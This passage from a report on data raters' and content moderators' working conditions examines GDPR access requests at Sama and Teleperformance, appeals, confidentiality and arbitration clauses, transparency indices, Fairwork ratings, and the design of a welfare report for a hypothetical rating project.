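Sama let workers email its data protection officer. Teleperformance made them use an online form that didn't let them request access and portability together. Its messages came from an address that didn't accept replies, and it sent one worker a broken link to a new form. Teleperformance later gave all three workers a link to their payslips, but two no longer had logins, and the third could see the payslips but not download them.

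| Worker | Main documents received | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| W1, Teleperformance | Appointment letter, data collection form, retention policy | No job description |
| W2, Teleperformance | Data collection form, retention policy | No contract |
| W3, Teleperformance | Contract, offer letter, data collection form | No job description |
| W4, Sama | Contract, confidentiality agreement, identity papers, background checks | Some payslips and a performance rating |
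| W5, Sama | Contract, confidentiality agreement, salary review, training records | Many of the identity papers and checks W4 received |

Teleperformance told W1 that it keeps employment data for five years, as Kenyan law requires. But it told W2 that it deletes performance reviews, attendance records, security camera footage and computer logs once an account has been inactive for more than 12 or 20 months. The records most useful in a dispute may therefore be gone if former workers wait two years to request them.

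Sama sent much more, but not consistently. The study lists about 40 kinds of documents, and fewer than half reached both workers, although they had done similar jobs. Sama sent W4's confidentiality agreement without its second page, which contained clauses 4 to 11, and supplied that page after another request.

### What the contracts showed

Teleperformance's contracts listed W1 and W3 as customer service representatives. W1 was told at hiring that the job was only translation, but then moderated content and trained new staff. W3 worked in a call center and also moderated content. A document describing W5's work at Sama didn't include the words "content moderation" or any warning about traumatic material. A worker who later seeks compensation for trauma would have to prove what the job actually involved.

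Teleperformance's contracts set a week of 45 to 48 hours and allowed the company to require more. Sama's told staff to work any assigned shift, and additional time when necessary, without extra pay. Contracts lasted from three months to a year. According to the study, a Sama worker received two one-year renewals, then one of a week, then one of three months. (The paper labels this worker W3, the code it gives elsewhere to someone at Teleperformance, so it isn't clear whose contract this was.)

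W1 earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $230) a month, or about $1.20 an hour at 45 hours a week. W3 earned 36,000 shillings a month. The Sama workers each received 40,000 shillings plus an allowance of 20,000, though W4's pay appeared only in the offer letter. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. W5's salary review showed a performance rating of 0 and a raise of 1,400 shillings.

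Sama's confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. They remained in force for five years after a worker's job ended and let Sama ask a court to order the worker to stop talking. Two workers weren't given copies when they were hired, so for years they could only guess what they weren't allowed to say.

Tighanimine and colleagues present the five cases as a proof of concept, not a representative sample. All five workers had already spoken publicly about their jobs and had expert help that most people lack. The companies may have treated them differently from other former staff. The study still provides stronger evidence about contract terms than interviews could, because the companies supplied the documents.

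Its claim that W2's missing contract violates the GDPR is weaker. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people have a right to a faithful copy of their data, but to whole documents only when they need them to understand the data or use their rights. The claim also requires that the GDPR apply to W2's case.

### Whether the GDPR reaches Nairobi

Apart from special cases such as embassies, Article 3 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers two situations. The first is when a company uses personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, such as an office. The second is when a company without an EU establishment offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behavior there. This second situation doesn't help a worker in Nairobi. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the GDPR covers any organization that processes personal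 data flowing into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned live, but Article 3 contains no such rule.

An example in the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) contradicts the data-flow argument. A Mexican retailer hires a Spanish company to process data about its Mexican customers. The data flow into the EU, but the retailer doesn't come under the GDPR. The Spanish company does, but only as a processor, and the GDPR requires controllers to answer access requests.

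The workers may still have been right to invoke the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board says the regulation applies regardless of people's location or nationality if the use of their data is tied to an EU establishment. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris. If managers there decide how the group handles staff records, as its "Global Retention Policy" suggests, the Kenyan workers have a good argument that the GDPR applies. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in the Netherlands, so its former workers would have to show a close link between that office's activities and their records.

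Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, then sent documents when the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. Citing the GDPR can therefore put pressure on companies, but no court or regulator decided whether the regulation applied.

Kenyan law may be more useful than the study suggests. The country's 2019 data protection act gives people a right to see their data, and regulations from 2021 require access within seven days. Neither Larkfield nor Quillwork has an office in Europe, but Juniper's Nairobi employees can rely on Kenyan law without first proving a connection with Paris or Amsterdam. Enforcement may be weaker than in the EU.

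### When a request counts as abuse

A man in Austria signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for a copy of his data 13 days later. The optician refused, pointing to reports that he regularly did this to companies and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 in compensation. In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* that even a first request can be abusive if the person makes it to artificially create a claim for compensation.

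The company has to prove that intention. Courts should consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon afterward they made the request and how they behaved. They can also consider a public record of many similar requests followed by claims. People who suffer damage from a GDPR violation can still claim compensation, unless their own conduct was the main cause. Refusing requests too readily is also risky, because the refusal itself can make the company liable, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

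A union might give all 250 of Juniper's German raters the same letter to send in the same week. The ruling doesn't address coordinated campaigns, but its reasoning gives Quillwork little basis for refusing the requests. The raters supplied their data to get work, and each is asking once to find out what happened to it. A shared template doesn't show bad intent. Quillwork would have a stronger case if the union told people to join Juniper just to send requests and collect €1,000 each.

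Under current law, raters don't abuse their right of access by requesting records as evidence for a wage claim. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice let a patient obtain his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible suit against his dentist. But the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could change this. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposed amendments to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers used access requests to learn how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. An Amsterdam court largely sided with them in 2023.

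The study, by researchers who oppose the proposal, predicted that such drivers could have a harder time under it, because a company could argue that they wanted evidence for an employment dispute. One of the researchers, Thomas Le Bonniec, also studied Outlier for the groups behind the complaints against it. Still, the concern is reasonable, since workers usually ask for their records because something has gone wrong at work.

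### Answering one rater's request

Jonas, a hypothetical Juniper rater in Leipzig, writes to Quillwork: "Please send me everything you have about me and explain my quality score." Quillwork should log the date and pause any scheduled deletion of his data. It should ask him to confirm the request from his account instead of demanding another passport scan, because the GDPR allows extra identity checks only when there is reasonable doubt.

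Quillwork then searches its own systems for payments, time totals, paste counts, scores, reviewers' notes and messages about him. Larkfield has his judgments and explanations under the code R-0882, so Quillwork can send Larkfield the code without his name and add the results to its reply. The contract between the companies should give Larkfield a deadline, such as three working days, because Quillwork could otherwise miss its own deadline while waiting for the lab.

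Client secrets are the hardest part of answering a request for records. Jonas's choice of answer B means little without the answers he compared, but those may come from an unreleased model, and the question may come from a user's private chat. Quillwork can give him his choice, his explanation, the date and a short description, such as "two answers about a rental deposit". If he needs the full text to dispute a rejection, he could read it on a secure page. Quillwork should remove other people's names, including the reviewer's if that could expose them to harassment, but keep what the reviewer wrote about Jonas. The GDPR protects trade secrets and other people's rights, but neither justifies withholding the whole file.

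A useful explanation of a rater's score would be, "Your score is 82 because you chose the expected answer on 41 of 50 control questions. Raters below 80 receive fewer tasks." In 2025 the EU Court ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an understandable account of how the company used their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

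If staff spend two hours on each file, requests from all 250 German raters would take 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for three people. The number of requests might justify an extension but not a refusal. An export tool built before the project starts would cut most of that work and help Quillwork meet Kenya's seven-day limit.

### Appealing rejected work and suspensions

An access request can show Jonas why he lost pay, but it doesn't get the money back. Quillwork needs an appeals process for that. The Platform Work Directive requires human review in the EU, but raters elsewhere need it just as much.

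Turki describes a related case that shows what human review should involve. Uber closed four drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human involvement. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the software's decision.

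A fair process for Juniper could work like this:

1. **Reasons.** Quillwork names the batch, the rule and the evidence. "You chose the expected answer on only 4 of 10 control questions in batch 31" gives a rater something to dispute, while "low quality" does not.
2. **A reply before the decision.** The rater has seven days to respond. Quillwork can pause an account immediately if it suspects a stolen password or a leak of users' chats, but not for ordinary errors.
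3. **A new reviewer.** Someone who played no part in the original decision looks at the work itself, not only the score. That person can restore the account and the pay, and earns no bonus for saving money.
4. **A deadline.** The rater gets a written answer within 14 days of appealing. If Quillwork misses the deadline, it pays for the disputed work and reopens the account.
5. **Back pay.** A rater who wins receives the withheld money and their usual earnings for the time they couldn't work.
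6. **No retaliation.** The people and software that assign tasks can't see who has appealed or requested records. Every three months, an auditor compares the work offered to those raters with the work offered to similar raters.

A German rater who completes 800 comparisons over twelve weeks at €1.39 each earns about €93 a week. If Quillwork wrongly suspends the rater's account for two weeks, it owes about €185 on top of any withheld pay. This sum is small for the company, but without it a rater who wins an appeal could still lose two weeks' income.

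In Britain, a 2025 law also lets people complain directly to an organization that they believe has broken data protection rules, as Baker McKenzie explains. Raters can use it to complain about a missing record or an unlawful screenshot, but it doesn't cover every dispute over pay.

### Confidentiality agreements and arbitration clauses

A broad confidentiality agreement can deter workers from complaining even if no court would enforce it. Under an agreement like Sama's, a worker may not know whether they can show a payslip to a colleague, and someone earning $1.20 an hour can't easily pay a lawyer to find out. Tighanimine and colleagues warn that workers who use the recovered documents in a dispute may need legal help to avoid a claim for breach of contract.

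The law limits these agreements, but unevenly. American labor law generally protects employees who discuss pay and conditions with each other, but not independent contractors. A federal trade secrets law protects both groups when they confidentially report a suspected crime to the government or a lawyer. In the EU, whistleblower protections also cover self-employed people, and nobody can sign those protections away.

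Larkfield's agreement can list the secrets it needs to protect, such as users' chats, and then add:

> You may talk to anyone about your pay, hours, working conditions and the general kind of work you do. You may show any document to a lawyer, doctor, union, regulator or court if you need their help.

Arbitration clauses also block complaints. They send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often ban group claims. The US Supreme Court upheld such bans for employees in 2018. A rater owed $625 may not find a lawyer for that claim alone, although thousands of identical claims would be worth pursuing together. Proceedings are often private, so other raters may never learn that someone won.

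Workers have sometimes used arbitration clauses against companies or had them struck down. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its contracts required, which meant paying millions of dollars in fees. That year Canada's Supreme Court struck down a clause that required an Uber Eats driver in Ontario to pay about $14,500 to begin arbitration in the Netherlands. Arbitration clauses generally don't stop people from complaining to a regulator, so a rater in Germany can still report a GDPR violation for free.

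Larkfield could require Quillwork to make arbitration optional and allow group claims. This would expose both companies to larger suits, but if Quillwork underpays 1,500 people in the same way, it makes little sense to hear each claim separately.

### What raters' associations have won

Workers have made some of their clearest gains in getting information. Turkopticon, the group for Mechanical Turk workers, has let them review the people who post tasks for more than fifteen years, so that others can avoid those who reject work unfairly. The African Content Moderators Union obtained contracts and confidentiality agreements that its members had never been given, and the researchers published their request template for other workers to use. Moderators in Kenya have also won the right to sue Meta there, but they have not yet won compensation.

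Pay gains are rarer. In January 2023, after campaigning with the Alphabet Workers Union, people who rated Google's search results for the vendor RaterLabs got a raise from about $10 an hour to at least $14. A year later, Google ended its contract with RaterLabs' parent company, Appen. The timing doesn't prove that Google retaliated, but the loss of the contract shows that a raise from a vendor lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the client.

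Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Koebler describes a large event in Nairobi in February 2026 where the association signed up new members. Its secretary general is Michael Geoffrey Asia, a former annotator.

Associations can help most when a single rater is afraid to complain. Under the GDPR, people can authorize a suitable nonprofit, such as noyb, to file a complaint for them. Quillwork could extend this to every country by letting raters choose an association to request records, attend appeal meetings and raise shared problems on behalf of a group. Quillwork would then have to answer a group's complaint without knowing which raters had raised it first.

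## Publishing a report on raters' working conditions

An appeal can recover one rater's pay, but it doesn't show whether 60 others lost money in the same way. Someone has to collect and publish figures on the whole workforce to show that. Labs and vendors currently publish very little about raters, and a lab can get a perfect score for transparency about data labor without disclosing any wages.

### What labs disclose now

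The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives AI companies one point for each of 100 items of information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven described their own practices, and the researchers searched public sources for the other six. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the companies could then respond. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but 55 of the 100 items were new, so the averages aren't directly comparable.

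The item most relevant to raters' welfare, "data laborer practices", covers a company's five largest sources of new human-generated data. The company must disclose what the workers earn, which countries have at least 25% of them, and what protections they have. For Juniper, Larkfield would have to name Kenya and the Philippines but could leave out Germany and the United States.

IBM got this point by answering that it had acquired no new human-generated data, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. But it had licensed existing data from Scale and generated more with other companies' models. People may have written or rated some of the material used to produce both sets of data, but the item doesn't cover those people.

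The AI company Writer also got the point. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company describes annotators who ranked model outputs for helpfulness and accuracy, lists 20 million pairs of "alignment data", and states that it is "not aware" of the labor practices of the third parties involved. That admission is enough under the scoring rules. The rule encourages companies to admit what they don't know, but it also gives the point to companies that never ask third parties about their labor practices.

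Even a complete answer wouldn't show that conditions are good. The index's sample answer includes an invented vendor that pays Kenyan workers 15,000 shillings a month, half of what one former Teleperformance moderator earned. A company that disclosed this wage would get the same point as one that disclosed a wage five times as high.

Companies scored an average of 31% on the 12 items about how they acquire data, three of which concern human-generated data. IBM scored 100% and OpenAI 8%. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero. Meta had previously disclosed the instructions it gave to people creating data, but no longer did. Google said it withheld information about its training data partly because attackers could poison the data. That risk may justify withholding the name of a dataset, but publishing raters' median wage would do little to help an attacker.

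Research papers sometimes give more detail. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, describes about 40 contractors and includes their instructions. It also reports a survey of 19 of them, most of whom agreed that their pay was fair, but it doesn't give an hourly rate.

Large technology companies also publish supplier codes, which are rules for the companies they buy from. Google's and Microsoft's codes require suppliers to follow laws on wages and working hours. Raters can learn from such a code what a vendor has promised, but they also need to know how often the vendor complies.

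### Fairwork's ratings of Sama and Appen

Fairwork, a research project coordinated by the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, rates companies' working conditions against five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle has two thresholds, worth one point each. A company gets the first point for pay if it pays at least the local minimum wage, and the second if it pays a living wage. Fairwork awards a point only when it has evidence, so a missing point can mean that the company fell short or that it couldn't prove it met the threshold.

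Sama at first met none of the ten thresholds. Tighanimine and colleagues recount that it then gave Fairwork more evidence and made 24 policy changes, which raised its score to 5 out of 10 in 2023. One of its commitments was to make one-year contracts the default, or to match contracts to project length where possible.

In the 2024/2025 follow-up, Fairwork (2025) recorded another 22 changes or commitments, including salary increases and clearer contracts, but lowered Sama's score to 3. Fairwork's *Sama (AI)* shows one point each for pay, conditions and contracts, and none for management or representation.

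Fairwork found that some conditions had improved since 2023 but had too little evidence for many of the thresholds, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse. A company can write a new grievance policy in a week, but it needs much longer to show that supervisors follow it. Citing only the number of policy changes would make Sama's record look better than its score does.

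Appen's score of 4 out of 10 covers only one center, in Imus, in the Philippines. Fairwork (2025) based the score on company documents, a staff survey, 14 in-depth interviews and evidence from managers. Appen reports a workforce of more than one million, many of them remote freelancers, and the score does not cover their conditions.

Fairwork also depends on companies to cooperate. When Fairwork (2025) rated HITL, the company put the researchers in touch with its subcontractors to help them gather evidence and recruit workers for the study. A vendor with more to hide could refuse. Tighanimine and colleagues used access requests partly for this reason.

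### Existing templates

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions for people who build datasets, covering a project from writing the task to maintaining the published data. Most concern the quality and meaning of the labels, such as whose perspectives the project included and how raters disagreed. About five concern how the project treated raters: what risks they faced and whether they knew beforehand, how they could contact the team, what they earned, whether they knew how the team would release the data, and whether they could withdraw their own.

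Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include labs and civil society groups, has guidelines for companies that buy data work. Under the guidelines, buyers should pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and give workers a way to communicate with the team. The OECD has incorporated the guidelines into its due diligence guidance on AI, according to Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights*.

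The machine learning conference NeurIPS requires a checklist with every paper. Researchers who used crowdsourcing state whether they included the full instructions and details of pay, described the risks to participants and obtained any necessary ethics approval. They may answer "no" if they explain why. The conference's code of ethics calls for paying at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. An American team would therefore pay a rater in Nairobi at least $7.25 an hour, about six times what the former Teleperformance moderator earned.

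All three are useful before a project starts, when the team can still change the price or the instructions. But none requires figures on unpaid hours, illness, rejected work or data breaches. A team could also answer the pay question by giving only an advertised rate.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act doesn't require labs to report raters' pay, hours or health. It does require companies that offer general-purpose models to document how they obtained and selected their training data, and to give regulators that documentation on request. Under the voluntary code of practice, these companies also document the methods and resources used to annotate data. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a description of labeling procedures where relevant.

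The Act also requires a public summary of training data. Wan and colleagues expect this to make companies more open about data in later editions of the index, but a lab can publish a complete summary without mentioning labor conditions.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them, by employment status, and the average hours and income of those who work regularly. Platforms don't have to publish this information, and an average can hide very low pay.

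### Designing a welfare report

A welfare report for a project like Juniper needs seven groups of figures. Effective pay is calculated with unpaid time included. The lowest decile is the level of pay that the worst-paid 10% of raters don't exceed.

| What to publish | How a vendor could game it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount by country and employment status | Leave out subcontractors' staff and people who quit | An auditor with access to payment records |
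| Median and lowest-decile effective pay | Use the expected time per task instead of the actual time | An auditor, by comparing payments with time records |
| Unpaid hours per 100 paid hours | Count only time on the task page | A raters' association, using work diaries from a random sample |
| Number of raters who see disturbing material, and the most hours anyone spends on it in a week | Label violent tasks "general" or omit work for other clients | An outside reviewer who reads a random sample of tasks |
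| Illness claims and the total cost of counseling | Discourage claims or end contracts before symptoms appear | Outside researchers who also survey former raters; the counseling provider |
| Share of work rejected without pay, appeals filed and appeals raters won | Let tasks expire instead of rejecting them, or make appeals difficult | An auditor who reviews rejected and expired tasks |
| Personal records held, records kept too long, and breaches | Omit backups and files held by monitoring companies | A security auditor, and raters who request their data |

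The diaries are worth the trouble because they capture unpaid work, most of which Quillwork's own time records would miss. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which counting unpaid work lowered the estimated median wage on Mechanical Turk from $3.76 an hour to $2.83.

Accurate figures can still be ambiguous. A low counseling bill may mean that raters are well, or that they don't trust the counselor. If Larkfield paid managers a bonus for a low number of illness claims, the managers would have a reason to discourage people from filing them.

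Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) lists four principles for formal company reporting: consistency, comparability, faithful representation and verifiability. Larkfield should therefore set its definitions before work begins, keep them the same from year to year and let someone else check the results. An auditor whom Quillwork chooses and pays has a reason to please it, so Larkfield should pay the auditor, and a raters' association should be able to reject the choice of auditor.

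Larkfield should also make one executive responsible for the figures. Partnership on AI notes that decisions affecting these workers are often spread across several teams. At a lab, one team might set the budget, another the guidelines and a third the secrecy agreement, so each could blame the others for a bad result.

### A one-page example

**All figures below, including the living-wage estimates, are invented.** They describe a version of Juniper in which some safeguards have failed.

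| Project Juniper, twelve weeks | Kenya | Philippines | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 600 employees | 400 contractors | 250 contractors | 220 contractors, 30 employees |
| Living-wage estimate, per hour | $2.20 | $2.50 | $16.00 | $25.00 |
| Median effective pay | $2.60 | $3.20 | $16.80 | $80.00 |
| Lowest-decile effective pay | $2.40 | $1.20 | $16.10 | $58.00 |
| Unpaid hours per 100 paid hours | 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
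| Raters who saw disturbing material | 200 | 140 | 80 | 80 |
| Most hours of it in one week, all Quillwork projects | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work rejected without pay | 0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Appeals raters won | None filed | 62 of 90 | 14 of 25, with the US | See Germany |

| Whole project | Result |
|---|---|
| Illness claims | Fewer than 20; the auditor has the exact number |
| Cost of counseling | $9,200 |
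| Face templates | 900 during the project, none now |
| Passport images kept past the deletion date | 35 |
| Data breaches | None known |
| Access requests answered on time | 38 of 41 |

The six hours in the Kenyan column show that someone in Nairobi exceeded the limit of one hour a week, probably because of work for another client. The appeals figures suggest a bigger problem in the Philippines. Quillwork rejected about 9,600 of the 320,000 judgments there, but raters appealed only 90 times and won 69% of those appeals. Raters probably appeal when they have a strong case, so a smaller share of the other rejections may be wrong. But if each appeal concerned one judgment, and even 23% of the unappealed rejections were wrong, Quillwork wrongly refused to pay for about 2,200 more judgments.

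### How an average hides low pay

Suppose Larkfield published only the average. If average pay is $2.90 in the Philippines and matches the median in the other three countries, the average for the project is:

(600 × $2.60 + 400 × $2.90 + 250 × $16.80 + 250 × $80) / 1,500 ≈ $17.95

The average hourly pay is more than California's minimum wage, although two-thirds of the raters earn only a few dollars an hour. If Quillwork halved everyone's pay in Nairobi, the average would fall by only 52 cents, because the American experts raise it so much.

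Reporting each country separately helps, but the Philippine average of $2.90 is also misleading. It is above the living-wage estimate of $2.50, yet 60 of the 400 raters earn $1.20 because Quillwork gave them long medical answers that take 16 minutes to compare instead of six, at the same price per comparison. The other 340 earn $3.20, which is therefore the median. Of the average, the median and the lowest decile, only the lowest decile, at $1.20, shows that some raters earn less than a living wage.

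The lowest-decile figure might not show it either. If only 30 people had received the long answers, they would make up 7.5% of the group, and the figure would be $3.20. The auditor should therefore also compare pay by type of task, length of service and gender, and publish any large gap.

### Publishing detail without exposing raters

Breaking the figures down further makes it easier to find badly paid groups, but also to identify people. The 30 American employees are enough to count as a group, but their lowest decile would cover only three people, whose colleagues might guess who they are. A reasonable rule is to publish the lowest decile only for groups of at least 100, so that it covers at least ten people.

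Regular reports create another risk. Suppose 20 lawyers earn an average of $60 an hour, one more joins, and the next report gives an average of $61. If the others' pay hasn't changed, anyone can work out what the newcomer earns:

21 × $61 − 20 × $60 = $81

Medians, rounding and annual instead of monthly reports make this harder.

Illness claims are harder to report, because even one serious case may matter to the public. Publishing "fewer than 20" protects the people who made claims, but readers can't tell whether there were 2 or 19. Quillwork could add up claims from all its projects over a year and publish the exact total if it is large enough. In the meantime, the auditor should be able to warn the labor inspectorate and other raters about a dangerous task without describing the people it harmed.

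Vendors can also use privacy as an excuse. Quillwork might say it merged the 60 underpaid raters with the other 340 to protect their privacy, although a group of 60 is large enough to report separately. The auditor should see the unmerged figures and decide which groups to merge after consulting a raters' association.

### Whether reports replace enforcement

Critics can argue that voluntary reporting lets a company look responsible without having to change anything, and the evidence partly supports them. Fairwork can lower Sama's score, but only a court can order the company to pay its former moderators. Companies can also stop taking part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted for the index agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too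 busy.

Sama changed its policies while Fairwork was assessing it, though nobody can tell which changes it would have made anyway. Published figures can also help enforcement. A labor inspector with a small staff could use the Juniper table to choose to look at the Philippines first, and a rater there could learn that $1.20 an hour is unusual even among raters on the same project.

Larkfield can make the report more than publicity by attaching consequences to it in the contract. For example, if any rater's effective pay is below the living-wage estimate, Quillwork could have 30 days to make up the difference. If the 60 underpaid raters each worked 80 hours, it would owe them:

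60 × 80 × ($2.50 − $1.20) = $6,240

Larkfield would pay if Quillwork didn't. Raters would need the right to enforce the clause themselves, because the two companies might otherwise agree to ignore it. The contract should also state that accepting this money doesn't waive any legal claim, because a rater who is legally an employee may be owed much more than the difference between $1.20 and $2.50.
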